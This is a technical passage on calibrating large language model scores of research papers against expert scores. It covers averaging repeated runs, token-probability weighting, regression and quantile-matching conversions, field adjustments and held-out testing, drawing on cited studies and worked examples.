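Averaging five scores gave a higher correlation than using one in all 16 of Thelwall and Mohammadi's tests. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* explains why with an invented example. Experts give four articles 4*, 3*, 2* and 1*, and a model scores each article five times. Its most common score is 3* for all four, but it gives the best article one 4* and the worst article two 2*s. The averages are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. They rank the articles correctly, although only one matches the experts' score.

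Repeating a request helps only if the scores vary, and Gemma's whole-star scores changed between identical requests no more than about 5% of the time. Changing the wording is one way to get more variation. In all 15 complete sets of equivalent prompts, averaging ten Gemma scores from different wordings beat the typical result of averaging ten from a single wording, though usually by less than 0.03. For the five other models, the average over all 58 wordings beat the best single wording, sometimes by a wide margin. That comparison overstates the benefit of varying the wording, because those models answered each wording only once, so an average of 58 scores was compared with a single score.

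Users can also average across models. Thelwall and Mohammadi combined 23 sets of scores from different models and prompts, and the combination had a correlation of 0.463 with Thelwall's scores, compared with 0.427 for the best single set. When departmental averages were the standard, the combination did worse than the best single set in five of the six fields. But users who combine models don't need expert scores to identify the best one.

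A cheaper approach uses the probabilities behind each score. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and it calculates the probability of each possible next token before choosing one. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, asked GPT-4o mini for a score without a report and retrieved the five most likely tokens at the point where the score appeared. They ignored any that weren't valid scores and calculated

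$$\text{raw score} = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the token for score *k*. In one of their examples, the probabilities were about 0.9968 for 3, 0.0032 for 2 and 0.00005 for 4, which gives 2.997. Another article received 3* in all five runs, so an ordinary average would be exactly 3. The probability of 4* ranged from 8% to 18%, however, and the average of the weighted scores was 3.12. The method can therefore separate articles that would otherwise tie. Because the probabilities themselves varied between identical requests, Thelwall and Yang still recommend averaging five weighted scores.

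They tested the method on 96,800 REF articles, using departmental averages as proxy scores. Of the methods they compared, it had the highest correlation with these proxies in 24 of the 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles, although the gains were small. It came first in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields. Asking for a score without a report made the stated scores worse than those from the usual prompt, but using the probabilities more than made up for the loss. The method requires access to the probabilities, which Google did not provide for Gemini at the time.

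Asking the model to state the percentage chance that each article belonged at each star level worked much worse. When Thelwall and Yang tried this with health and life science articles, more than half of the responses were the same: 10% for 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*. Those percentages give a weighted score of 2.9, whatever the article's quality. They also didn't match the model's own scoring, which gave these articles 3* more than 90% of the time and never gave 1*. Thelwall and Yang suggest that the model was repeating a plausible pattern that depended little on the article.

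The token probabilities closely matched how often the model gave each score. But a 99% probability of the token "3" means only that the model will almost always answer 3. Experts may still think the paper deserves 2*.

### Why each configuration needs its own conversion

Suppose that a model's long-run average score for a paper differs from the experts' score by *b*, and that single runs vary around that average with standard deviation σ. If the runs are independent, the expected squared error of the mean of *m* runs is

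$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

More repeats shrink only the second term. If *b* is half a star and σ is 0.4, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is 0.64 for one run, 0.53 for five and 0.51 for 30, and it can never fall below 0.5. A very stable score may also be nearly useless. When Langfeldt and colleagues submitted the Sheffield articles to Gemini 2.0 Flash as PDFs, 95.2% of its 1,740 scores were exactly 3, although the school had rated the articles at four different levels.

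Changing the configuration changes *b*. In the second 51-article experiment, the average raw score for the same articles ranged from 2.49 to 3.22, depending on the model and input. The averages also shifted in Thelwall's 2026 study of two models and two kinds of input, and the effect of adding the full text varied with the topic. Yet the average scores of the 15 journals in that study had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 across the four configurations. A new configuration can therefore leave a ranking almost intact and still make the conversion wrong. The rule that Thelwall fitted to GPT-4o's abstract scores in 2024 roughly doubled every difference between raw scores, so applying it to GPT-4o mini's full-text scores would have rated the average article nearly half a star too high.

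The best conversion also depends on how many runs are averaged. Single scores vary more than averages, and much of the extra variation is random, so the best straight-line conversion for single scores is flatter. The reliabilities from the first experiment imply that a line fitted to averages of 15 runs would be more than three times as steep as one fitted to single runs. Applying the steeper line to single scores to save money would greatly exaggerate the differences between papers.

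Users should therefore record the exact model version, the full prompts, how they prepared the text, the settings and the number of repeats. If any of these change, they need to score the anchor set again and refit the conversion, but they can reuse the experts' scores.

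## Fitting the conversion from raw scores to expert scores

After choosing a configuration, the user has a raw score *x* and an expert score *y* for every item in the anchor set. Fitting a conversion means finding a rule *g* that makes *g*(*x*) close to *y*. The best rule depends on whether the user wants accurate scores for individual papers or the right number of papers at each level, because a rule that does one well usually does the other less well.

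### Four basic conversions

A *mean shift* adds the average gap between the two sets of scores:

$$g(x) = x + (\bar{y} - \bar{x})$$

The bars stand for averages over the anchor set. This rule assumes that the evaluator is too lenient or too strict by the same amount for every item. It requires estimating only one number, so a small anchor set is enough, but it doesn't correct compression.

*Linear regression* also stretches or shrinks the scores:

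$$g(x) = a + bx, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2} = r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}, \qquad a = \bar{y} - b\bar{x}$$

Here *r* is Pearson's correlation, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the raw and expert scores. Of all straight lines, this one has the smallest total squared error on the anchor set. Fitting a straight line means assuming that an extra raw star corresponds to the same number of expert stars all along the scale. This assumption would be false for an evaluator that separated weak papers well but gave almost the same score to all good ones.

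*Isotonic regression* replaces the straight line with the rule that has the smallest total squared error among all rules that never fall as the raw score rises. The procedure lists the expert scores in order of raw score. Wherever an expert score is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until no score is lower than the one before it. The converted score therefore rises in steps. The method assumes only that experts rate papers with higher raw scores no lower on average. With few anchors, each step depends on a handful of papers, and the anchors provide no guidance on raw scores outside their range.

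*Quantile matching* gives each raw score the expert score of the same rank:

$$g(x) = F_Y^{-1}\big(F_X(x)\big)$$

$F_X(x)$ is the share of raw scores at or below *x*, and $F_Y^{-1}$ finds the expert score with the same share at or below it. A raw score that is higher than 90% of raw scores becomes the expert score that is higher than 90% of expert scores. The conversion is accurate for single papers only if the evaluator ranks them much as experts would. Users can fit this conversion, like a mean shift, without knowing which expert score belongs to which paper. The proportions that the REF publishes would in principle be enough, provided the evaluator scored the same papers. But without paired scores, nobody could check whether the evaluator's ranking matched the experts'.

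The table applies all four rules to the five invented papers from the first section, except that the evaluator now ranks E above D.

| Paper | Experts' score | Raw score | Mean shift | Linear regression | Isotonic regression | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.5 |
| C | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
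| D | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| E | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Isotonic regression gives D and E the same score because the evaluator ranks them in the opposite order from the experts. Quantile matching reproduces the experts' set of scores exactly but assigns two of them to the wrong papers. The low errors on the right of the table mean little in themselves, because a step function with four steps can closely fit the scores of almost any five papers.

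### Thelwall's equation

Thelwall fitted a straight line to the 51 articles from his own career, using the average of 30 GPT-4o scores for each title and abstract:

$$\text{expert score} = 2.05 \times \text{raw score} - 3.4$$

The equation leaves a raw score of 3.24 unchanged, lowers scores below that and raises scores above it. For example, 3.0 becomes 2.75, and 2.5 becomes 1.73. A raw score of 3.7 becomes 4.19, which is above the scale's maximum of 4. Converted scores above 4 can be replaced with 4, and those below 1 with 1. This replacement never increases the error, because no expert score lies outside those limits. It affects raw scores above about 3.61 or below about 2.15.

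The conversion reduced the mean absolute error from 0.62 to 0.50. For comparison, giving every article the author's average score of 2.75 would produce an error of about 0.72. The largest improvement was for GPT-4o with full texts, from 0.69 to 0.50. GPT-4o mini's raw scores for full texts had an error of 0.75, slightly worse than using the average for every article, and conversion reduced it to 0.60.

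Thelwall measured all these errors on the articles he had used for fitting, and he warns that the errors after conversion are probably too low. Fitting alone explains little of the difference. With 51 articles and two fitted numbers, the error expected in theory on similar new articles is about 4% higher, at 0.52. But this estimate doesn't account for the selection of GPT-4o with abstracts as the best of seven combinations of model and input, and it applies only to more articles that the same author wrote and scored himself. Thelwall advises others to refit the equation on at least 50 articles that they have scored to their own standard.

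Because $b = r s_y/s_x$, a steep slope in such an equation can simply mean that the evaluator's scores are bunched together, so it does not show that the evaluator is good. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full texts had the steepest slope of the seven, 3.38, but its rank correlation with the author's scores was lower than GPT-4o's.

### Accurate single scores or a realistic spread

A slope of 2.05 looks like a large stretch, but it is too small to restore the author's spread of scores. Thelwall doesn't report standard deviations, so the following example uses round numbers that fit his results. Suppose the raw scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the expert scores average 2.75 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the correlation is 0.68. The regression slope is then 0.68 × 0.9/0.3, or 2.04, almost the same as his. To give the converted scores the experts' full spread, the slope would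 have to be 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the two sets of scores have distributions of the same shape, quantile matching uses exactly that steeper line:

$$g(x) = \bar{y} + \frac{s_y}{s_x}(x - \bar{x})$$

| Raw score | Thelwall's regression | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| 2.7 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| 3.0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 3.3 | 3.37 | 3.65 |
| 3.7 | 4.19, capped at 4 | 4.85, capped at 4 |

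Regression gives scores closer to the average because the raw score predicts the expert score imperfectly. Articles with a raw score of 3.3 include some good ones and some ordinary ones that the evaluator overrated, so the best guess for any one of them is below the matched score of 3.65. Quantile matching doesn't separate the evaluator's errors from real differences between articles, so it stretches both.

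Before capping, the typical errors (the square root of the average squared error) are

$$\text{regression: } s_y\sqrt{1-r^2} \qquad\qquad \text{matching: } s_y\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With these numbers, the typical errors are 0.66 and 0.72, compared with 0.90 for giving every article the average. Matching makes the typical error about 9% larger, and this gap widens as the correlation falls. Below a correlation of 0.5, matched scores have a larger typical error than giving every article the average. In Sandström and Thelwall's study of Swedish fellowship applications, the best model's correlation with the experts was 0.33. Matching its scores to the experts' distribution would make the typical error 16% larger than giving every application the average.

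However, regression underestimates how many papers get top scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the experts in this example would give 3.5 or more to 20% of papers. Quantile matching also gives 20%, but regression gives only 11%. A university that used regression to forecast how many of its papers would score 3.5 or more would therefore predict about half as many as the experts would find.

Regression is therefore the better choice for estimating the score of a particular paper, such as one a committee is considering for submission. Quantile matching is suited to describing a whole collection or reporting where a paper ranks among others. It restores the distribution only for the population used to fit it, so an unusually strong department would still get the wrong share of top marks. The section "Correcting averages and pass rates" covers that problem.

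Random error in the experts' scores makes the regression slope harder to estimate but doesn't change it on average. It also widens the distribution of expert scores, and quantile matching copies that extra spread. If single experts' scores have a reliability of 0.5, half of their variance is random error, and scores matched to them will be about 1.4 times as spread out as a large panel's consensus. Reproducing a consensus therefore requires matching to averaged or agreed scores.

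The measure of success can also favour one method. Many essay-marking studies use a version of weighted kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size. If the two sets of scores have the same average, this kappa equals *r* after matching but only $2r^2/(1+r^2)$ after regression. In the example, kappa is 0.68 after matching and 0.63 after regression, even though matching produces larger errors.

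*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of this size. In its system, a model answers a fixed checklist and cites passages of the text as evidence. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples combines the answers into one score, quantile matching restores the spread of the human scores, and a last step rounds the result to a permitted mark. When GPT-4o mini marked student essays, kappa was 0.71 with the full system and 0.66 without quantile matching. The formula predicts a fall from 0.71 to 0.67, so the choice of measure alone would produce roughly this result. Removing quantile matching also lowered kappa on the other three datasets.

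### A jury that was too strict

Expert scores for research papers are rarely published, but medicine provides a detailed example. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI models on patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For 300 patients, panels of two specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis. Assessing the models' diagnoses and those ward doctors had recorded at the time required more than 10,000 scores, far too many for the specialists, so a jury of three models compared each diagnosis with the panel's. The jurors gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, the list of alternative diagnoses, clinical reasoning and patient safety.

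The specialists also scored 330 diagnoses, 300 from AI models and 30 from the wards. The jury's scores were about one point lower than the specialists' on average. Adding that difference to every score would have corrected the average but turned a raw 5 into about a 6. Bassett and colleagues instead used isotonic regression, fitting a separate curve for each juror on each of the four scales. Since the jurors used whole numbers, each curve is a list of at most five converted values.

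After conversion, the average gap was zero, as the method guarantees on the data used for fitting. The best and worst performers kept their order but moved closer together. On a composite of three scales, GPT-5.1 rose from 3.35 to 4.01 and the ward diagnoses from 2.50 to 3.57, so the difference between them shrank from 0.85 to 0.44. Across all the groups compared, the variation from best to worst fell from 29% to 13%.

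Bassett and colleagues attribute the compression to the scale's upper limit, since raising every score while keeping 5 as the maximum leaves less room for differences. Regression towards the average probably contributed too, because the jury's rank correlations with the panels were only 0.52 to 0.68. Pulling scores towards the average is appropriate for a single diagnosis, where a low score may be a juror's mistake. Averages over hundreds of diagnoses contain much less random error, so the converted gap of 0.44 may understate the difference the specialists would have found.

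The effect on extreme scores was larger still. Before conversion, 29 of GPT-5.1's 288 diagnoses had a composite score below 2, the study's threshold for a serious safety risk. After conversion, only one scored below 2.5. The second threshold is in effect stricter, as the study acknowledges, because conversion raised scores by about a point and the threshold rose by only half a point. But regression makes very low scores rare whether or not dangerous diagnoses are rare, so neither figure is a safe estimate of how many diagnoses the specialists would have called dangerous. Estimating that number would require a method designed for counting.

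Other medical evaluators err in the opposite direction. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, had five models apply yes-or-no criteria to 6,853 cases that physicians had already judged. The physicians found the criterion satisfied in 77% of cases. GPT-5's rate was nearly 19 percentage points lower, while the largest open models were too lenient. A correction fitted to one model could therefore make another model's scores less accurate.

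### Seventeen conversions compared

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 conversions on five datasets in which people had rated AI-written text on a five-point scale. GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models rated the same items, and 30% of the data was held out from fitting. The table gives the median results for three of the basic methods. The first row is calculated from the improvements the study reports.

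| Conversion | Mean absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact agreement with human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

The third column is the average distance scores would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Both kinds of regression made individual scores much more accurate. But linear regression hardly changed the overall distribution, and isotonic regression left it further from the human one than the raw scores were. Quantile matching made individual scores more accurate and also brought the distribution closer to the human one.

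Conversion did not improve the ranking. The median rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. A rule that always rises with the raw score cannot change this correlation, because it keeps the items in the same order. Isotonic regression can create ties, and a few of the 17 methods can reorder items, but the median didn't change for them either.

Given the formulas above, it is surprising that quantile matching did not reduce accuracy for single items. One plausible explanation is that the formulas concern squared error, which regression minimises, while Subasic and colleagues measured mean absolute error. Squared error counts a two-point miss four times as heavily as a one-point miss, and absolute error counts it only twice as heavily. Another plausible explanation is that matching produces scores that people actually gave, which helps when many ratings fall on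 the same few marks. The study tested neither explanation. The differences of 0.02 to 0.04 between methods are too small to justify preferring one for accuracy alone, particularly as the study fitted isotonic regression once but updated the other two methods as each new anchor arrived.

Results depended more on the dataset than on the method. Four of the datasets applied the same criteria to every item, and most methods worked well on them. The fifth, BiGGen Bench, uses different criteria for each item, and no method did well on it. Subasic and colleagues conclude that users should fit a separate conversion for each task or criterion. In research assessment, this would mean fitting separate conversions for originality, significance and rigour if experts had scored them separately.

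Conversion can also make a cheaper model good enough. On average across all the methods, it closed 84% of the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5, leaving a difference of 0.023 points. But the gap between GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B grew from 0.082 to 0.197, perhaps partly because up to a fifth of the small model's responses were unreadable. A user could reasonably check how a smaller model does after conversion before paying for a larger one.

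### How many anchors a flexible curve needs

More anchors allow more complicated curves, but it is unclear when they are worthwhile. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a straight line with a flexible curve produced by a small neural network, each fitted with 100 and with 1,500 anchors. The raw scores were 0.71 points too low on average, and all four fits reduced this gap to less than 0.08. The table gives the mean absolute errors on 200 held-out items, compared with 0.738 without conversion.

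| Conversion | 100 anchors | 1,500 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Flexible curve | 0.340 | 0.320 |

Morandi recommends the line for small anchor sets and the curve for large ones. The evidence for the line at 100 anchors is that its converted scores more closely matched the shape of the reference distribution. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the line scored 0.031 and the curve 0.058, both on a single random draw of the data. When Morandi repeated the line's fit on 50 draws, it averaged 0.060, no better than the curve's one result. He did not repeat the curve's fit, so there is little evidence that the line does better at 100 anchors.

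A larger problem is that no human scored anything in this experiment. The reference scores were GPT-4's ratings of AI-written answers, taken from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Morandi generated the "biased" scores from these ratings with a formula, without using a real evaluator. The formula lowered and compressed the ratings and added a bend that no straight line can fit. The experiment therefore shows that a flexible curve can find a bend known to be there. It provides no evidence that real evaluators' scores have such a bend, or that 1,500 human-scored anchors would be worth their cost.

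The finding that the line stops improving after 100 anchors is easier to accept, because it doesn't depend on who supplied the labels. A line has only two numbers to estimate, and once they are reasonably precise, more anchors can't make it fit a curved relationship. Human-marked essays show the same pattern. When Hong and colleagues converted GPT-4o mini's plain overall scores, weighted kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.54 with 100 anchors and stayed there with 200. Subasic and colleagues found that, for methods fitted in one go, ten times as much data reduced error by only 4.3%.

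An organisation with one raw score per paper will therefore gain little accuracy from anchors beyond the first 100 or 200, though it may need many more to test the conversion or compare fields. Better information from the evaluator can improve accuracy more than extra anchors can. The checklist system reached a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.54 for the plain score, using the same model, essays and 200 anchors.

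### Conversions that use more than the score

All the rules so far give two papers with the same raw score the same converted score. To give them different scores, a conversion must use other information, such as each paper's length, field or the evaluator's written comments on it.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a method called Bridge that can take such features into account. It assumes that every item has an underlying human score, $Z^h$, on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. The model's underlying score is

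$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^{\top}X$$

where *X* is a list of features, such as length or tone, and γ contains one weight for each. A positive weight means that the feature raises the model's score more than human judgement would justify. The human mark depends on where $Z^h$ falls among a set of cut-off points $\alpha_k$:

$$P(\text{human mark} \le k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_k - Z^h)}}$$

To fit the conversion, the user first gets the model's probability for each possible mark, either from its token probabilities or by asking the model many times. The user then converts each item's probabilities into a single number, $Z^l$. Finally, the user substitutes $(Z^l - \gamma^{\top}X)/\beta$ for $Z^h$ and estimates the cut-offs and weights from the human-scored items.

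Bridge produces a probability for each mark instead of a single converted score. Suppose the cut-offs between the four star levels are −2, 0 and 2, and a paper's estimated $Z^h$ is 0.5. The formula gives the paper an 8% chance of 1*, 30% of 2*, 44% of 3* and 18% of 4*. The average mark is 2.73, and the most likely is 3*. Using probabilities avoids assuming that the step from 1* to 2* is as large as the step from 3* to 4*. It also eases the conflict between accurate single scores and a realistic spread. The average can be used to judge one paper, and adding up the 4* probabilities over many papers estimates how many deserve 4*, without stretching any paper's score.

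Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six models and between 20 and 320 human labels. They used two datasets, one with marks on a five-level scale and one recording which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Bridge consistently beat the models' unconverted probabilities, and the version without features achieved most of the improvement. That simpler version is therefore a sensible default for a small anchor set.

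The features were more useful for finding out where models and people differ. In these data, all six models gave longer answers lower scores than people did, after allowing for other features. On the five-level dataset, the weight for length ranged from −0.39 for GPT-4.1 to −0.83 for its smallest version. Researchers had often reported that AI evaluators favour long answers, and some had built corrections for it, but subtracting points for length here would have moved the scores further from the human ones. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that corrections should start from the difference between models and people, because both may be right to reward a feature. They also caution that the weights describe associations, not causes. Length could stand for something else that people value, such as completeness.

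The evaluator's written report is another source of information. Two papers might both receive 3*, but one report mentions a small sample as a minor limitation and the other describes a fatal flaw in the design. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, use software that turns each report into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, written φ(*e*). Their simplest conversion adds these numbers to an ordinary regression:

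$$g(e, x) = \theta^{\top}\phi(e) + bx + c$$

If every weight in θ is 0, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, the conversion returns the raw score. The list may contain hundreds of numbers, more than a typical anchor set can support, so the fitting procedure minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights. It sets the size of the penalty by repeatedly leaving out some anchors and predicting them. The published version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), reports that these conversions consistently beat the original evaluators on the measures they were fitted to optimise. They were also competitive with a larger model and with retraining the evaluator.

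Unlike a monotone conversion, this one can put a paper with a lower raw score ahead of one with a higher raw score, so it can correct the ranking where the basic methods can't. It also carries a risk for research assessment, because a report on a paper nearly always reveals the paper's topic and methods. If the experts in the anchor set marked interview studies harshly, the regression could attach negative weights to the language of interview studies, even if nobody decided to include such a penalty. Users can look for this by comparing the size of the correction across fields and methods.

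### Adjusting by field

The most contentious extra feature in research assessment is the field. In its simplest form, the adjustment is a constant for each field *f*:

$$g(x, f) = a + bx + c_f$$

Including $c_f$ could correct for differences between fields in evaluators' average scores that may have nothing to do with quality. Thelwall suggests, for example, that models may use different scales for different types of research, or classify quantitative work more easily. The objection is that some fields in some universities do produce better work, and an adjustment could erase that difference.

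Much of this disagreement comes from using one name for two procedures. Suppose an evaluator's raw scores average 3.1 for genetics papers and 2.8 for patient studies. One procedure gives both groups the same average. It requires no expert scores, but it assumes that the groups are equally good and, as critics fear, erases any real difference between them. The other procedure estimates $c_f$ from papers that experts have scored. If experts average 3.0 for both groups, the estimate removes the gap. If experts instead score genetics 0.3 stars higher, and a raw star is worth one expert star, $c_f$ is the same for both groups and the gap remains.

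The second procedure is clearly better when expert scores are available, but it assumes that the experts are right about the difference between fields. Their standards may vary by topic, as Xu and colleagues' study of conference papers suggests. If genetics panels are generous and clinical panels severe, fitting $c_f$ to their scores reproduces both tendencies. Leaving $c_f$ out does not avoid this problem, because a single conversion assumes that a given raw score means the same thing in every field. Having assessors from both fields score the same papers would help, though they too have their own views of what good research looks like.

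There is also a practical difficulty, since most fields will have few anchors. Morandi describes a compromise for a similar problem, though without testing it. The user estimates each field's adjustment but moves it towards the average for all fields, by more when the field has fewer anchors:

$$\hat{c}_f = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_f} \times \text{observed gap}$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of anchors in the field, σ is the typical error for a single paper, and τ is how much the true adjustments vary between fields. With 10 anchors, σ = 0.66 and τ = 0.15, an observed gap of 0.4 stars leads to an adjustment of 0.14 stars. With 200 anchors, the adjustment would be 0.36 stars.

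Adding the same constant to every paper's score in a field doesn't change their order, so a department choosing among its own papers within one field can ignore the dispute. The choice matters when a university compares geneticists with nurses for the same promotion, because an adjustment of 0.3 stars may decide who ranks higher. The university should calculate the results with and without the adjustment and, where they differ, ask people who know both fields to read the work.

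## Testing the conversion on work it has not seen

Held-out papers give a fair test of a conversion only if nobody used them to choose the model, the prompt or the conversion method.

### Holding papers out

The data has to be split before anyone sees results. Subasic and colleagues tested every conversion on the same held-out items, so no method could look better by getting easier ones. On Texas's school tests, a scoring engine trained on human-scored answers to each question marks most of the written work. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), 70% of the human-scored answers are used to train the scoring models, 15% to combine them, and the last 15% to test the result.

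Anyone who tries 17 conversions on the held-out papers and reports the best one has, in effect, fitted the conversion to those papers, so they no longer provide a fair test. The testing organisation ETS therefore tells developers to use the evaluation sample only on the final model (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022, *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*).

With 100 or 200 anchors, a single split leaves too few papers for a precise test. The usual alternative is *cross-validation*. The user divides 200 papers into five groups of 40, fits the conversion on four groups, predicts the expert scores for the fifth, and repeats this until every paper has a prediction from a conversion fitted without it. Papers from the same laboratory should stay in the same group. If the university plans to score departments outside the anchor set, it should hold out whole departments to test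 the conversion on the harder task of scoring new ones.

### Two baselines

An average error of half a star is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is to predict the average expert score from the fitting papers for every held-out paper. Another is to use a second expert's independent score for each held-out paper as the prediction.

Suppose the consensus of a large group of experts varies between papers with variance *V*, and one expert's random error has variance $\sigma_e^2$. If *E* is the evaluator's expected squared error against that consensus, the expected squared errors against a single expert's score are

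$$\text{average for all: } V+\sigma_e^2 \qquad \text{second expert: } 2\sigma_e^2 \qquad \text{evaluator: } E+\sigma_e^2$$

When one expert's reliability is 0.5, *V* equals $\sigma_e^2$, and giving every paper the average score is exactly as accurate as using a second expert's score. When reliability is below 0.5, as it is for many peer-review scores, the average is more accurate. An evaluator that ignores the paper can therefore be "as accurate as a human reviewer", which is another reason to report rank correlation as well.

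Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, combine the comparison with the average and an allowance for expert noise in one number:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE} - \sigma_e^2}{V}$$

MSE is the evaluator's mean squared error against single experts. A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction of the consensus, and 0 means no improvement over always predicting the average score. In the earlier example, regression had a typical error of 0.66 and expert scores had a standard deviation of 0.9. Measured against single experts, the conversion removes 46% of the squared error left by predicting the average. If those experts' reliability is 0.6, PRMSE is 0.77, because much of the remaining error comes from noise in the experts' scores. Calculating PRMSE requires a second expert reading for at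 least some papers.

### What the agreement measures miss

Mean absolute error is easy to interpret because it is in stars, but it does not show whether scores are too high or too low, or how the errors are spread across papers. A value of 0.5 could mean that every paper's score is half a star out, or that half the scores are exactly right and the rest are a full star out. A conversion can also achieve a lower error by shrinking all scores towards the average, as Subasic and colleagues point out.

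Quadratic weighted kappa compares the squared differences between converted scores *g* and expert scores *y* with those that would result from pairing the two sets at random:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of }(g-y)^2}{s_g^2+s_y^2+(\bar g-\bar y)^2}$$

The intraclass correlation reaches a similar result by splitting the variation into parts. For two sets of scores on *n* papers, the version that Li and colleagues used becomes

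$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_I-MS_E}{MS_I+MS_E+\frac{2}{n}(MS_R-MS_E)}$$

where $MS_I$ measures variation between papers, $MS_R$ the overall gap between evaluator and experts, and $MS_E$ what is left over. For the raw scores in the first section's table, which had a Pearson's correlation of 0.99, kappa is 0.39 and the intraclass correlation is 0.45. With many papers the two nearly coincide, so there is little point in reporting both. They also depend on the mix of papers, and fall when the papers are all of similar quality even if the errors stay the same size.

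A plot of differences against means shows more than any single number. Each paper is a point, with the converted score minus the expert score on the vertical axis and the average of the two on the horizontal. Leniency shifts the whole cloud of points above zero, and papers with very large errors stand out. Medical researchers call this a Bland–Altman plot and usually add lines that enclose about 95% of the differences. With a typical error of 0.66, those lines would be 1.3 stars above and below the average difference, making a band 2.6 stars wide, which is large for a four-level scale.

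However, the plot can mislead after regression. Regression makes converted scores less spread out than expert scores, so the points slope downwards even when the fit is correct. In the running example, they would fall by about 0.45 stars for each star along the horizontal axis. Plotting the differences against the converted scores alone avoids this, because a correct regression produces no slope there.

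The same problem affects reports of error by score level. In this example, papers that experts scored 4 would get converted scores averaging 3.33, and papers they scored 1 would average 1.94. This limits how well converted scores can identify the very best and worst work, but it doesn't mean the rule is badly fitted. Users can check the rule by grouping papers by converted score instead. Papers converted to about 3.3 should have expert scores averaging about 3.3. The test should include both groupings, followed by the average difference between converted and expert scores, with its margin of error, for each field, method and type of paper that matters to the user.

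### A bias that averages to zero

Suppose a university tests its conversion on 100 papers, and the overall bias is exactly zero.

| Papers | Number | Converted minus expert score | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 80 | +0.1 | +8 |
| Qualitative | 20 | −0.4 | −8 |
| All | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If an expert would give a laboratory paper and a qualitative paper the same score, the laboratory paper is scored half a star higher. Laboratory papers score 0.1 too high and qualitative papers 0.4 too low, so shifting every score by the same amount cannot correct both.

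A more flexible curve has the same problem. Laboratory papers worth 2.5 and qualitative papers worth 3.0 both have a converted score of 2.6, so any curve must give them the same new score. If four in five papers with that score are laboratory papers, the value with the smallest squared error is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 3.0, or 2.6, which is the score they already have. Flattening the curve would narrow the gap between the groups, but closing it completely would require giving every paper the same score. The university needs either a rule that accounts for the type of paper or a better evaluator.

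The held-out set also needs enough papers to reveal a bias. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.66 stars, the margin of error for 20 qualitative papers is about 0.29 stars, so a bias of −0.4 is detectable. If the university had held out only 30 papers, six of them qualitative, the margin would be 0.53 stars and the same bias could easily be mistaken for chance.

### Rules from essay marking

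Testing companies had to decide when a machine's marks were good enough long before language models could mark essays. The most widely used rules come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by the ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) lists the limits these rules set, along with some that other testing programmes added.

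| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference, all test takers | No more than 0.15 either way |
| Standardised mean difference, each subgroup | No more than 0.10 either way |
| Weighted kappa between machine and human | At least 0.70 |
| Fall in kappa compared with two humans | No more than 0.10 |
| Fall in exact agreement compared with two humans | No more than about 5 percentage points |
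| Human standard deviation divided by machine's | Between 2/3 and 1.5 |

The *standardised mean difference* is the machine's average minus the humans' average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes limits comparable between scales. With a standard deviation of 0.9 stars, a limit of 0.15 is about 0.14 stars and a limit of 0.10 is 0.09 stars. The university's conversion would pass the overall check with a difference of zero, but both groups would fail the subgroup check, with differences of +0.11 and −0.44.

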